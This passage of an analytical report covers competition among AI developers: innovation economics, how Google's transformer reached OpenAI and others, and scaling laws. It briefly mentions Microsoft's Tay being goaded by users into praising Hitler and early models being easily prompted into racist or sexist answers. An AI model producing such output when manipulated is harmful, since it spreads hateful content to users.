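Chips are the only asset that gained value in all three columns. This may not continue, since all three changes happened to suit large amounts of parallel computation.

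The list may also leave out the asset that matters most. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj predict that whoever controls data and compute will control the AI economy. In a post on their paper, the economist Joshua Gans agrees that both are serious complementary assets but doubts that they will be the decisive ones. In the 1990s, he and many others expected the telephone companies to win the internet because they owned the connections to people's homes. Google, which did not exist when these worries began, won because it solved the internet's biggest problem, finding useful information. Gans thinks the winner in AI will also be whoever solves its biggest problem, but he admits he doesn't know what that problem is.

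His analogy is better evidence about who makes money from AI than about who builds the strongest models, because more compute improves models in a way that the telephone companies' cables did not improve search engines.

### A change that destroys skills and makes data centres more valuable

The transformer made expertise in recurrent networks obsolete and large data centres more valuable. A developer with fifty experts in recurrent networks and a large data centre might, for example, compete with a startup that has ten transformer experts and a few rented chips. The startup should win if only skills matter, but if only data centres matter, the established developer should win once its staff have learned the new method, which they can do from published papers.

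Rothaermel and Hill's approach would be to ask whether data centres are generic or specialised, and the answer depends on scale. They look generic because chips that train one kind of neural network can usually train another, and cloud companies rent them to anyone. But nobody can rent a hundred thousand advanced chips at short notice. At that scale, entrants cannot quickly build data centres or buy access to them, which is the same property that protected the drug companies.

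We would then expect entrants to ally with the owners of data centres, much as the biotechnology company Genentech allied with the drug maker Eli Lilly to sell the first genetically engineered insulin. OpenAI did this when it trained its models in Microsoft's data centres. The change strengthened Microsoft as an owner of computing infrastructure, while OpenAI overtook much larger companies as a developer of models. The same change can therefore entrench the owners of an asset and still change which of the developers who use it lead.

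Google invented the transformer and had plenty of chips, data and users, so obsolete skills do not easily explain why it lost the lead to OpenAI. Google was probably too slow to build products on the new method, which can happen even to a firm with up-to-date skills.

### Who or what the label describes, and when it applies

An innovation can make one firm's skills obsolete while building on another's, yet researchers often label the whole innovation competence-destroying. Utterback lists integrated circuits as competence-destroying when minicomputer makers adopt them and, in a separate entry, as competence-enhancing, which is reasonable if the entries refer to firms with different skills. He also lists photolithographic aligners as competence-destroying, although Henderson and Clark, who studied that case, emphasise that architectural innovation both enhances and destroys competence.

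Labelling the whole firm is also too imprecise. When biotechnology arrived, Lilly's chemists lost much of their advantage, while its insulin business and sales force became more valuable. The label makes most sense for a single asset of a single firm under a single change. To judge the whole firm, we would also have to decide how much each asset matters, and nobody has good estimates of that for AI developers.

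Tushman and Anderson thought that people can recognise discontinuities only in retrospect. Rothaermel and Hill agree that nobody can predict the effects of an undiscovered technology, but they think prediction becomes possible soon after the discovery. When researchers published a practical way to recombine DNA in 1973, an observer could have worked out that it would change how companies discovered drugs but not how they tested and sold them. This took at least a decade to become obvious, and in the meantime many biotechnology companies tried and failed to become complete drug companies.

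Labeling a change as one that makes skills obsolete or one that builds on them would be more useful if researchers did it before the outcome, using a measurable criterion. One study that Rothaermel and Hill cite estimated that a scientist moving from traditional drug screening to genetic engineering lost more than 80% of their skills. An equivalent measure for AI might be how many months a good language-model researcher needs to become productive with a new method.

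A possible shift to world models is a chance to apply this distinction in advance. The text collections of today's language-model developers would probably lose much of their value, because world models learn from video and physical interaction. Chips would probably keep their value, because the world models under development are also large neural networks. How far the skills of language-model researchers would carry over is much less clear, and may depend on which of several competing designs works.

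## Why a leading firm may be slow to adopt a better method

Even a leading firm with the staff, money and equipment that a new method requires may adopt it late, because the method is worth less to it than to a rival. Economists have modelled these incentives since the 1960s, and their results depend heavily on how serious a threat the leader faces.

### A leader with no rivals

Suppose a leading company earns 10 a year with its current method and would earn 12 if it alone had a better one. If nobody else can develop the new method, the company gains only 2 a year from it, because the new profit replaces the old. A newcomer has no profit to replace, so even if it had to share the market and earned only 5 a year, it would have more reason to do the research than the leader.

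The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that a monopolist gains less from an invention than an outsider would, because the new profit replaces profit it already earns. This is now known as the replacement effect. If a new method raised profits from 10 to 100, the monopolist would gain 90 and an outsider who captured the whole market would gain 100. In Arrow's model, the difference is never larger than the monopolist's existing profit, so it matters less for very valuable inventions.

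Arrow assumed that only the monopolist could invent. He wrote that a temporary monopoly, which other firms can challenge with their own innovations, is closer to competition than to monopoly. By that standard no AI developer is a monopolist, since even OpenAI has repeatedly lost first place to Anthropic and Google.

### A leader with something to lose

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied to Arrow in 1982 with a model in which an entrant can compete for the invention. Gilbert's survey *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (2006) compares the model to an auction, because the firm that spends most on research is certain to win the patent.

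In the example, suppose the entrant would earn 5 with the new method and the leader's profit would then fall to 4. The leader would earn 12 if it won and 4 if it lost, so winning is worth 8 to the leader and 5 to the entrant. The leader can spend slightly more than 5 a year to win and still keep nearly 7, which is better than 4. Its current profit of 10 no longer affects the decision because it will not earn 10 whoever wins.

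The leader has more at stake than the entrant whenever its profit as the only seller is higher than the two firms' combined profit after entry, here 12 against 9. This is usually true, because competition lowers prices. The leader would even pay for a patent it never used, because it would then earn 10 instead of 4, a gain of 6 compared with the entrant's 5.

Several of the model's assumptions do not fit AI. In the model, a patent keeps everyone else from using the invention, but rivals built their own reasoning models within months of o1's release. An AI developer that outspends an entrant therefore gains at most a head start, and it cannot suppress a method by leaving it unused.

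AI also has several leading firms. Gilbert points out that if an industry has many identical firms, a patent on a small improvement is worth almost as much to an entrant as to one of them. If OpenAI spent heavily to keep a startup out of the market, it would pay the whole cost, but Anthropic and Google would share the benefit. But Gilbert also cites Jan Boone's finding that when firms compete aggressively, the most efficient one gains most from a cheaper production process. Fierce competition among AI developers could therefore help the leader stay ahead.

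An entrant could also sell its discovery to the leader. In the example, the method is worth 5 a year to the entrant and 8 to the leader, so both gain from any price in between. Salant (1982) argued in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* that if firms can sell patents, entrants that are better at research will win the race and the leader has no reason to outspend them. The leader then keeps its position without making the discovery itself. An AI company can do something similar by buying a startup or hiring its researchers.

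### Nobody knows when the discovery will come

Gilbert and Newbery's result depends on the biggest spender winning for certain. In 1983 Jennifer Reinganum showed that this result can reverse if research is uncertain. In her model, spending more raises a firm's chance of making the discovery but never guarantees it. The leader keeps earning its current profits until somebody succeeds, so it can have less reason than a challenger to speed up the discovery.

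Suppose the new method is so good that whoever finds it will earn 40 a year and the other firm will earn nothing. In an auction, both firms have 40 at stake and neither has an advantage. Now suppose each firm would find the method at an average rate of 0.2 times a year, and investors discount future profits by 10% a year. Leaving out research costs, a firm's value while both are still searching is

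*V* = (*π* + 0.2*W* + 0.2*L*) / (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2),

where *π* is its current yearly profit, *W* is its value if it finds the method first and *L* is its value if its rival does. Finding the method first is worth 400 to either firm, and coming second is worth nothing. While they search, the leader is worth 180 and the entrant 160, because the leader earns 10 a year in the meantime. An immediate discovery would therefore gain the leader 220 and the entrant 240, so the entrant has more reason to spend. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, concluded that the incumbent will make the discovery less than half the time.

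When the improvement is smaller, the leader can still have more to gain than an entrant, even if discovery is uncertain. With the earlier profits of 12, 5 and 4 and the same rates of discovery, an immediate discovery gains the leader 36 and the entrant 30. Gilbert found it easy to construct plausible examples in which a monopolist spends more than twice as much as an entrant, as long as the old technology remains a close substitute for the new one.

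The leader's incentive to search also depends on how likely the entrant is to succeed. If the entrant's rate of discovery in that example were 0.02 a year, the leader would gain only about 11 from making the discovery immediately. A leader that underestimates the entrant's chances will therefore search less than it should, even if it makes no other mistake.

Reinganum's model leaves out past research, which can help a firm make its next discovery. In some models that Gilbert reviews, a leader with a large enough head start can make its rivals give up. But Ulrich Doraszelski's simulations showed that a leader may cut its research spending and rely on what it already knows, while the follower spends more to catch up.

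*Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) cites several empirical studies which found that challengers have more incentive to innovate than firms defending a position. The best evidence for the replacement effect, in which a firm delays innovating because it would threaten sales of its existing products, comes from hard disk drives. In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (2013), Igami fitted a model to industry data from 1981 to 1998. Established makers were slower to innovate than entrants, despite having lower costs and strong reasons to act first. Igami estimated that the replacement effect explains at least 51% of the delay.

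A history of the same industry, *Rigid Disk Drive Industry*, emphasizes customers more. The leading makers worked hard on the components their best customers wanted and overlooked new markets, where entrants were selling drives with new designs. Those drives then improved rapidly. The two explanations are compatible, since Igami's estimate does not rule out other causes.

### How less experience can put a follower ahead

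A leader can also reject a new method because the method is worse at first. *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) uses this idea to explain why leading countries lose their position, as the Dutch did to the English, and notes that the same mechanism could work on a smaller scale, such as between regions.

Their model has two countries, Britain and the United States, with equal numbers of workers who make food or manufactured goods. Workers in both countries are equally productive at making food. In manufacturing, workers become more productive as their country gains experience, but by less each time. Firms learn from each other within a country, so they all benefit from its manufacturing experience.

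Britain starts far ahead and makes all the manufactured goods, while the US grows food. The US gains no manufacturing experience, so Britain's lead grows. Britain also has higher wages, 1.5 times American ones if people spend 60% of their income on manufactured goods and 40% on food.

Suppose a new technology is better than the old one for workers with equal experience of both, but nobody has used it yet. A British worker makes 12 units a day with the old technology and would make only 9 with the new one, so British firms have no reason to switch. An American worker could also make 9 with the new technology, for two-thirds of the pay. If the daily wage is 1 in the US and 1.5 in Britain, a unit costs 0.111 to make in the US with the new technology and 0.125 in Britain with the old one. American firms therefore enter the market, as they would at any output above 8 units a day.

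American workers improve quickly because they are new to the technology, while British workers are close to the limit of theirs. If the old technology can never produce more than 13 units a day and the new one can reach 20, the US eventually overtakes Britain. The US then becomes the high-wage leader with long experience of one technology, and the next new technology could reverse the positions again.

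British firms would not switch even if they knew all this. Each firm's learning benefits the whole country, so a firm that switched early would bear the extra cost but receive only a tiny share of the benefit. It does better to wait until the new technology is cheaper. These choices can be bad for Britain as a whole, and Brezis and colleagues note that a well-informed government might pay firms to switch. Arrow's monopolist, by contrast, holds back to protect its own profits.

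### Whether AI developers fit the model

Brezis and colleagues list four conditions for a follower to overtake the leader in this way. The new technology must look worse at first to experienced producers but eventually offer large improvements. Experience with the old technology must not help much with the new one, and the follower must have much lower wage costs.

A paradigm shift in AI offers large improvements by definition, but a new method is not always worse at first. Reasoning models cost more to run, but they clearly weren't worse, since OpenAI's o1-mini took first place on Epoch AI's index as soon as it came out. World models are a much better example of a method that starts out worse. They cannot yet do most of the writing and programming that customers pay language-model companies for, so a developer that moved its best staff to them would fall behind for a while.

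The model's condition is that experience with the old method is of little use with the new one. The shift to reasoning training does not meet this condition, because experience with the old method remained useful. The transformer came closer to meeting it, and world models might too.

Followers in AI have no obvious cost advantage. They buy chips on the same world market as the leaders, and Chinese developers have more trouble getting advanced ones. But a leader may give up more by using its chips for a new method, because those chips could serve paying customers or improve a model that already sells. A startup without customers gives up little by spending all its compute on an unproven idea. This works somewhat like the wage difference in the economic model, except that a leader such as Anthropic could match a small follower's whole compute budget with less than a tenth of its own.

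The biggest difference is who benefits from learning. Britain fails to switch because no single firm can capture the benefits of the country's experience. An AI developer keeps much of what it learns, at least until rivals copy it, so it can accept worse results for a year to gain experience with a method it expects to prove better. It can also run the old and new methods side by side.

For these reasons, the leapfrogging model poorly describes how reasoning models spread. It would explain a change of leadership through world models only if the incumbents refused to invest in them early.

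### Why AI developers can switch quickly

Some observers argue that AI developers are not tied to older methods at all. Developers replace their models every few months anyway, so dropping an old method costs them less than scrapping machines built to last for decades costs a factory owner. Customers do not have to change anything, because a company can put a new model behind the same chatbot. After o1 came out, the other leading developers quickly adopted reasoning training, including those with successful models of the older kind.

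The replacement effect is also weak when profits from the old method will not last. A developer whose model leads for seven weeks has little profit to protect, and if it delayed a better model, it would mostly lose customers to rivals. OpenAI sold o1 alongside its older models, which were still useful for quick and cheap answers, so o1 added to its existing business instead of replacing it.

However, the quick adoption of reasoning is evidence of how firms copy a method that already works. The replacement effect mostly concerns the earlier stage, when a firm decides how much to spend looking for a better method that might not exist. A leading developer could neglect that search and still adopt the result quickly. An outsider would then make the discovery, and the leader would lose first place only briefly.

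A leading firm may resist even a method that already works. Stratechery argues that Nokia should have adopted Android, Google's phone software, and competed on its excellent manufacturing and distribution. Nokia refused because it wanted to control its own software. Samsung was willing to use Android, copied the iPhone and thrived. Stratechery sees a similar risk for Apple and Amazon, whose plans for AI conveniently match their existing businesses. Apple wants to run AI on its devices, and Amazon wants to sell it as one more cheap cloud service.

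Google had a stronger reason to hesitate, since a chatbot that answers questions could reduce clicks on search advertisements. Stratechery raised this concern in early 2023 but later praised Google for adapting well. OpenAI and Anthropic had no older business to protect when they began selling language models. Now they have one, and they will have the most reason to protect it if the next method threatens their chatbots and coding tools instead of improving them.

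## The transformer: how Google's architecture reached its rivals

Google invented the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and today's other chatbots, and its researchers published it in June 2017. OpenAI launched ChatGPT more than five years later. Google already had a business that chatbots might threaten. People who worked there in those years disagree about why it lost its lead.

### What the 2017 paper changed

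Before 2017, the standard language systems were recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and updates a running summary after each. The summary after token 100 depends on the summary after token 99, so a text of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 consecutive steps, however many chips the developer owns. Developers could train on several texts at once, but long texts filled the chips' memory quickly.

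Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the running summary. Their model computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. To find how relevant one token is to another, it multiplies the first token's query by the second token's key, number by number, and adds up the products. It then turns these scores into weights that add up to 1 and takes a weighted average of the values:

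Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*.

Here *Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, *d* is the length of each query and key, and softmax turns scores into weights. Suppose the model is processing the last word of "the bridge collapsed". After division by √*d*, the scores are 0 for "the", 2 for "bridge" and 0 for "collapsed". Softmax gives "bridge" a weight of about 79% and splits the rest equally, so the new representation of "collapsed" draws mostly on "bridge". Without the division by √*d*, long queries and keys would produce very large scores, one token would get nearly all the weight, and the model would learn slowly.

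Because the formula ignores word order, Vaswani and colleagues also add numbers to each token to mark its position. When they train the model to write, they block it from using later tokens so that it cannot copy the answer.

During training, the whole text already exists, so chips can do all of this as a few large matrix multiplications, and the calculation for one token does not have to wait for the previous one. The number of sequential steps is therefore the same for ten tokens as for 10,000. When a transformer writes its own text, it still produces one token at a time.

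Attention takes less calculation than recurrence for short texts but more for long ones. For a text of *n* tokens, each represented by *m* numbers, the work in an attention layer grows with *n*²*m* and the work in a recurrent layer grows with *nm*². Vaswani and colleagues used 512 numbers per token. By these formulas, attention takes about a fifth as much work as recurrence for a 100-token sentence, but about twice as much for a 1,000-token text. A developer with many chips should still prefer attention for the longer text, because attention lets it spread the work across them and finish sooner. The design therefore suited companies with large clusters.

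Vaswani and colleagues tested the transformer on translation using BLEU, which scores a machine translation from 0 to 100 by how much it overlaps with human translations. From English into German, the transformer scored 28.4, compared with the previous best of 26.36 from a combination of several Facebook models. From English into French, it scored 41.8 with about a fiftieth of the computation that Facebook's combined models needed to score 41.29.

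The large transformer trained for 3.5 days on one machine with eight Nvidia chips. A smaller version trained in 12 hours and beat every earlier system at translating English into German. Training the large model took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the estimated figure for DeepSeek-R1 is roughly 170,000 times higher. A university laboratory could have repeated the final run. Finding the design probably took far more compute, since "Attention Is All You Need" mentions that Niki Parmar, one of its authors, tested "countless model variants".

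### From the paper to ChatGPT

Google published the transformer's design and released its code in a library called Tensor2Tensor. In June 2018, a year after the transformer paper, OpenAI released its first GPT model. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained it on a large amount of ordinary text, then adjusted it for tasks such as answering questions, for which they had few labelled examples.

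OpenAI's copying delay was therefore at most 12 months, and its researchers used some of that time to develop a new use for the design. None of the transformer's eight authors worked there yet, so the paper and the code were enough for a capable team to build on the design.

Google released its own pretrained transformer, BERT, in October 2018, and it beat GPT on standard tests of language understanding. BERT learned by filling in words hidden within a text, which made it good at interpreting text but poor at writing it. Google later used it to interpret search queries. GPT learned by predicting the next word, so its training also taught it to write. OpenAI kept that approach in much larger models, including GPT-3 in 2020.

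Google engineer Daniel De Freitas started a chatbot as a side project with few official staff and recruited colleagues who could spend a fifth of their time on projects of their choice. Google described the chatbot, Meena, in a 2020 paper and reported training it on 40 billion words from public social media conversations. Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the transformer paper, joined the project, and the team renamed the chatbot LaMDA and trained it with more data and compute.

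Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* recounts how De Freitas and Shazeer tried to get their chatbot, LaMDA, released. They asked Google to give outside researchers access, build it into Google Assistant and offer a public demonstration. Executives repeatedly refused outside access and a public demonstration, while the Assistant team ran experiments but released nothing. In May 2021, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented two recorded conversations in which LaMDA played the dwarf planet Pluto and a paper airplane. He personally asked De Freitas and Shazeer to stay but would not promise a release, and they left late that year to found Character.AI.

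In August 2022, Google finally let a limited number of people try LaMDA, in an app with three functions, one of which allowed conversation only about dogs. ChatGPT launched three months later with far fewer restrictions, and a million people signed up within five days, according to Hindustan Times' *How Google Got Its Groove Back and Edged Ahead of OpenAI*.

Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. In a promotional video, Bard made a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet's shares fell 8%. That year, Google also merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, and released its first Gemini model. Gemini still trailed ChatGPT in many ways. Google first took the lead on Epoch AI's index with Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, 28 months after ChatGPT's launch.

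### Where the eight authors went

All eight researchers who wrote the transformer paper had left Google by the end of 2023. The paper credits them equally but also describes what each did.

| Author | Part in the work | What they did next |
|---|---|---|
| Jakob Uszkoreit | Proposed replacing recurrence with attention | Co-founded Inceptive, which designs medicines (2021) |
| Ashish Vaswani | Designed and built the first models with Polosukhin | Co-founded Adept (2022) and Essential AI (2023) |
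| Illia Polosukhin | Designed and built the first models with Vaswani | Co-founded NEAR (2017), which became a blockchain company |
| Noam Shazeer | Proposed the scaled attention formula and running several copies of it in parallel | Co-founded Character.AI (2021), returned to Google (2024), left for OpenAI (2026) |
| Niki Parmar | Built and tested model variants | Co-founded Adept and Essential AI, later joined Anthropic |
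| Llion Jones | Wrote the initial code | Co-founded Sakana AI in Tokyo (2023) |
| Łukasz Kaiser | Helped build Tensor2Tensor | Joined OpenAI (2021) |
| Aidan Gomez | Helped build Tensor2Tensor | Co-founded Cohere in Toronto (2019) |

"Attention Is All You Need" had eight authors, and only Łukasz Kaiser joined OpenAI before ChatGPT's release. He arrived a year after GPT-3. Their departures from Google therefore cannot explain how OpenAI learned to use transformers, though Google did lose people who could have built better ones.

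The other seven founded companies, none of which is among the ten developers now working at the largest scale. Uszkoreit and Polosukhin had different goals, so their companies are not failed attempts to reach the frontier. But Character.AI, Adept, Essential AI and Cohere all set out to build language models. Knowing the transformer as well as anyone did not make up for having much less money and compute than OpenAI or Google.

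Google bought back some of this expertise in August 2024, when it paid a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and hire Shazeer, De Freitas and some of their colleagues. Investors had valued the startup at $1 billion the year before. The Hindu's *Google appoints former Character.AI founder as co-lead of its AI models* reported that Shazeer joined Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals as a leader of Gemini. In June 2026, less than two years after the deal, Reuters' *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* reported that he was leaving for OpenAI and described him as a key figure in Gemini's progress against ChatGPT.

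### Why Google fell behind

The simplest explanation for how the transformer reached Google's rivals is that Google published it. If Google had kept it secret, OpenAI could not have built GPT on it a year later. But publication does not explain why Google fell behind, since Google had the same paper, the people who wrote it and far more compute. Secrecy might not have delayed rivals for long, because researchers at Facebook had already built a translation system without recurrence, and many others were using attention inside recurrent networks.

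The evidence that Google feared for its reputation is stronger, because it concerns specific decisions. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager for the chatbot Meena, told reporters that Google's leaders rejected even a limited release because it did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. Some employees remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had goaded into praising Hitler in 2016. Google had also had public disputes with its AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, who said the company fired her over a paper on the risks of language models, and the engineer Blake Lemoine, who claimed in 2022 that LaMDA was sentient. Lemoine said Google dropped a plan to release a version of LaMDA that May after his claims caused controversy inside the company.

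Early models posed real risks. Julia Winn, who worked at Google Brain, recalled that testers could easily prompt them into racist or sexist answers. Fortune (2023) reported that an experimental Google writing tool produced dull, clichéd sentences and showed some gender bias. Google's spokesman argued that a research prototype is far from a product people can safely use every day, and Bard's error about the telescope supports him. OpenAI worried about similar harms and in 2019 initially withheld its GPT-2 model from the public. It still gave researchers a version, which is roughly what the Meena team had asked Google to do.

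In *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman says Google was unwilling to undermine its existing revenue and business models, not merely cautious. That would be an example of the replacement effect. Search advertising brought in most of Alphabet's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022, and current and former employees confirmed that executives worried about that business. But Suleyman left Google to found a rival chatbot company, and no public document shows that Google held back a product to protect search.

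Google's handling of Assistant suggests that protecting advertising revenue was not its only reason for holding back. More than 500 million people used Assistant each month for tasks such as checking the weather. A better chatbot there should have threatened advertising less than one in the search engine, but Google did not release one. The threat to search has also been slow to arrive. Huxiu's *谷歌开始夺回主导权* (2026), an investor's commentary whose title means "Google begins to retake the lead", puts Google's search advertising revenue in 2025 at about $230 billion and ChatGPT's revenue at just over $20 billion, though it forecasts that search revenue will eventually fall by 20% to 30%.

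Google's organisation probably slowed it too. Advisor Perspectives (2023) cites an estimate that Google had 7,133 people working on AI, while OpenAI had about 150 AI researchers. Former Google scientists and engineers said that when the transformer was new, they had to get ideas through several layers of management. Google still produced the transformer and BERT within 16 months, so management seems to have delayed products more than research. Google also ran Brain and DeepMind as separate laboratories until 2023. Employees told Mint's *How Google finally leapfrogged rivals with new Gemini rollout* that Google had since broken down internal barriers and consolidated its work on models. Google then returned to first place, which is some evidence that these changes mattered, but in the same period it also spent billions on chips and rehired Shazeer.

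Google may also have had different priorities for AI. Winn said Google did not at first consider chatbots central to its AI plans, and BERT improved a product Google already had. According to The Indian Express' *Google AI chief Demis Hassabis becomes Alphabet chief scientist in leadership shakeup*, some people who had worked with Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said he often put science ahead of making money and opposed projects that could have improved Google's position in the AI race. His allies inside Google deny this. OpenAI, meanwhile, concentrated on one line of language models.

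Caution best explains why Google had no public chatbot in 2022. But Google abandoned much of that caution within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, so caution does not explain why it needed another 28 months to build the leading model. In May 2023, Google's best public model was still well behind GPT-4. The split between its laboratories, the loss of staff such as Shazeer and its attention to other goals are more plausible causes of this gap.

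Suleyman has also called LaMDA "ChatGPT before ChatGPT" (ITPro, *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’*). If he is right, Google could have led from the start had it been bolder. His claim is hard to check because Google never let outsiders compare the full LaMDA with OpenAI's models of the same period.

### How far the transformer reset the order

Google invented the transformer, and in late 2018 its BERT model scored higher than OpenAI's GPT on published tests of language understanding. OpenAI soon made greater use of the transformer's ability to generate text, and it led with GPT-4 after the architecture had spread throughout the industry.

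This looks like a reset if we compare only Google and OpenAI, because Google lost its lead to a laboratory founded in 2015. But ChatGPT came five years after the paper, so it is hard to credit the change to the transformer alone. In that time, OpenAI bet on scale and decided to launch a chatbot, while Google decided not to.

OpenAI's rise also depended on Microsoft, a much richer company that invested $1 billion in 2019 and a reported $10 billion more in early 2023, and supplied the data centres. OpenAI had to raise money from investors because it couldn't fund its research from profits, as Google could. With Microsoft behind it, OpenAI could overtake Google, but Cohere and Character.AI, whose founders had helped invent the transformer, could not. The evidence for a reset is therefore weaker among companies that had to pay for their own compute.

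Google's later record is also a reason not to call the change permanent. In November 2025, Gemini 3 beat competing models on more than a dozen tests, but Google soon fell behind again. According to The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026), Google delayed its next flagship model by two months because it trailed rivals in areas such as coding in internal tests.

In August 2026, Hassabis handed day-to-day control of Google DeepMind to his deputy, Koray Kavukcuoglu. Dean and Vinyals left to found a startup called Discovery Loop. With their departure, all three of Gemini's 2024 co-leads had left. The Straits Times' *Google AI veterans depart in seismic leadership shift* (2026) reported that the Nobel laureate John Jumper had also left, to join Anthropic. Google invested in Discovery Loop and agreed to supply its cloud computing, so it may still benefit if its former staff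 find the next method.

Less than three months later, Google was briefly first again. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59 points on Artificial Analysis' index, one more than Claude Opus 5.5 and two more than GPT-6 Astra (Tom's Hardware, *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, 2026). Google initially limited access to people working on cyber defence. By mid-November Google was behind Anthropic and OpenAI again, though according to a Huxiu commentary in early December, Carbon had caught up with GPT-6.2 Astra.

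Huxiu expects Google to gain in a long contest because Google has designed its own AI chips since 2015 and can run models cheaply on them. Carbon did cost several dollars less per test task than Claude Opus 5.5. Google started designing AI chips before its researchers invented the transformer, and continued while OpenAI was ahead.

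## Scaling up language models: who followed OpenAI and how fast

By the end of 2018, any capable laboratory could build a transformer. OpenAI then pulled ahead, mainly by making its transformers much larger. OpenAI and DeepMind each published a paper on how much a model improves with more spending on training, and DeepMind's partly contradicted OpenAI's.

### What OpenAI measured

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported that the loss of transformers, or their error in predicting the next token, fell smoothly as the number of parameters, the amount of text or the amount of compute increased. The largest model tested was about two million times the size of the smallest.

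When text and training time were plentiful, the loss was proportional to *N*^−0.076, where *N* is the number of parameters, so doubling a model's size cut its loss by about 5%. When compute was divided sensibly between model size and text, the loss was proportional to *C*^−0.05, where *C* is compute. Ten times the compute therefore cut the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times as much.

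Those returns were predictable, though they look poor. The curves showed no sign of flattening at the largest sizes, and the shape of the network had little effect on loss. A model with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Kaplan and colleagues added that a small, smooth fall in loss could hide a large change in what a model can do.

A developer that trusted these results could train a series of small models, extend the curve and estimate how well a much larger model would perform before paying to train it. According to the results, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times as much text.

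### What DeepMind corrected

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow in the same proportion, so with ten times the compute, each should grow about 3.2 times.

Part of the disagreement came from how training runs end. Developers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to the parameters during a run, and the small adjustments at the end improve the model. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model, about 130 billion tokens long, and estimated the result of a shorter run from the loss partway through. A run planned for that shorter length would already have reached its small adjustments and scored better. Short runs therefore looked worse than they were, which made small models trained for a long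 time look like the best use of a small budget. The error was smaller for large budgets, so the best model size appeared to grow faster with the budget than it really does.

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their results with the formula

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*ᵅ + *B* / *D*ᵝ,

where *L* is the loss, *D* is the number of training tokens and the other letters are constants. *E* is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third shrinks as it reads more text. A developer that enlarges only the model soon gains little, because the third term stays the same.

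*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the resulting rule of thumb as about 20 tokens per parameter. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens needs about 6*ND* FLOP, or 120*N*² under the rule. DeepMind had used 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP to train Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The rule suggests that a model with about 69 billion parameters would have used that compute better.

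Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens using about as much compute as Gopher. On MMLU, which has exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6%, Gopher 60.0% and OpenAI's GPT-3 43.9%. Chinchilla and Gopher were the team's only comparable runs at large scale, so the result supports the general direction of their claim better than their exact numbers.

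A developer that accepted the correction would build a model a quarter of the size for the same money. The smaller model would also be cheaper to run, but it would need far more training text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with a trillion parameters should be trained on about 21 trillion tokens, 70 times as many as GPT-3 was.

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but companies with many users also have to pay to run their models. Small models cost less to run, so many of these companies train them on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Alibaba, for example, trained Qwen2.5-72B on 18 trillion tokens, or 250 per parameter.

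DeepMind's correction cut the compute needed to match GPT-3 to about a third, according to *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 case studies for Rethink Priorities. DeepMind published the method, so every developer could make the same saving, and more of them could reach a fixed target such as GPT-3.

### Why richer companies did not scale first

OpenAI built GPT-3 largely by scaling up GPT-2, from 1.5 billion parameters to 175 billion. It kept GPT-2's architecture except for the attention patterns, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes eight versions of GPT-3, the smallest with 125 million parameters, all trained on 300 billion tokens. Average accuracy across 42 tests rose with size, and it rose fastest when the prompt included a few examples of the task, according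 to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). Scaling counts as a paradigm shift because developers could keep improving models by making them larger.

Training GPT-3 was still a bet, because the largest model that Kaplan and colleagues had tested was about the size of GPT-2. OpenAI had to trust that the curve would hold over another hundredfold increase in size. Kaplan and colleagues had also calculated that their scaling laws would have to break down by about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than three times the compute that GPT-3 needed, though they warned that this figure could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

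Rethink Priorities estimates that the compute for GPT-3 cost about $49 million, including experiments and failed attempts, with a plausible range of $15 million to $130 million. In 2022, Google's parent Alphabet took in $49 million in revenue about every hour and a half.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, six months before Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws. Under the agreement, Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and the two companies planned to build AI supercomputers together. The investment followed a demonstration of GPT-2, according to *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, a Latent Space podcast interview with David Luan. GPT-3's estimated cost was about 5% of the investment.

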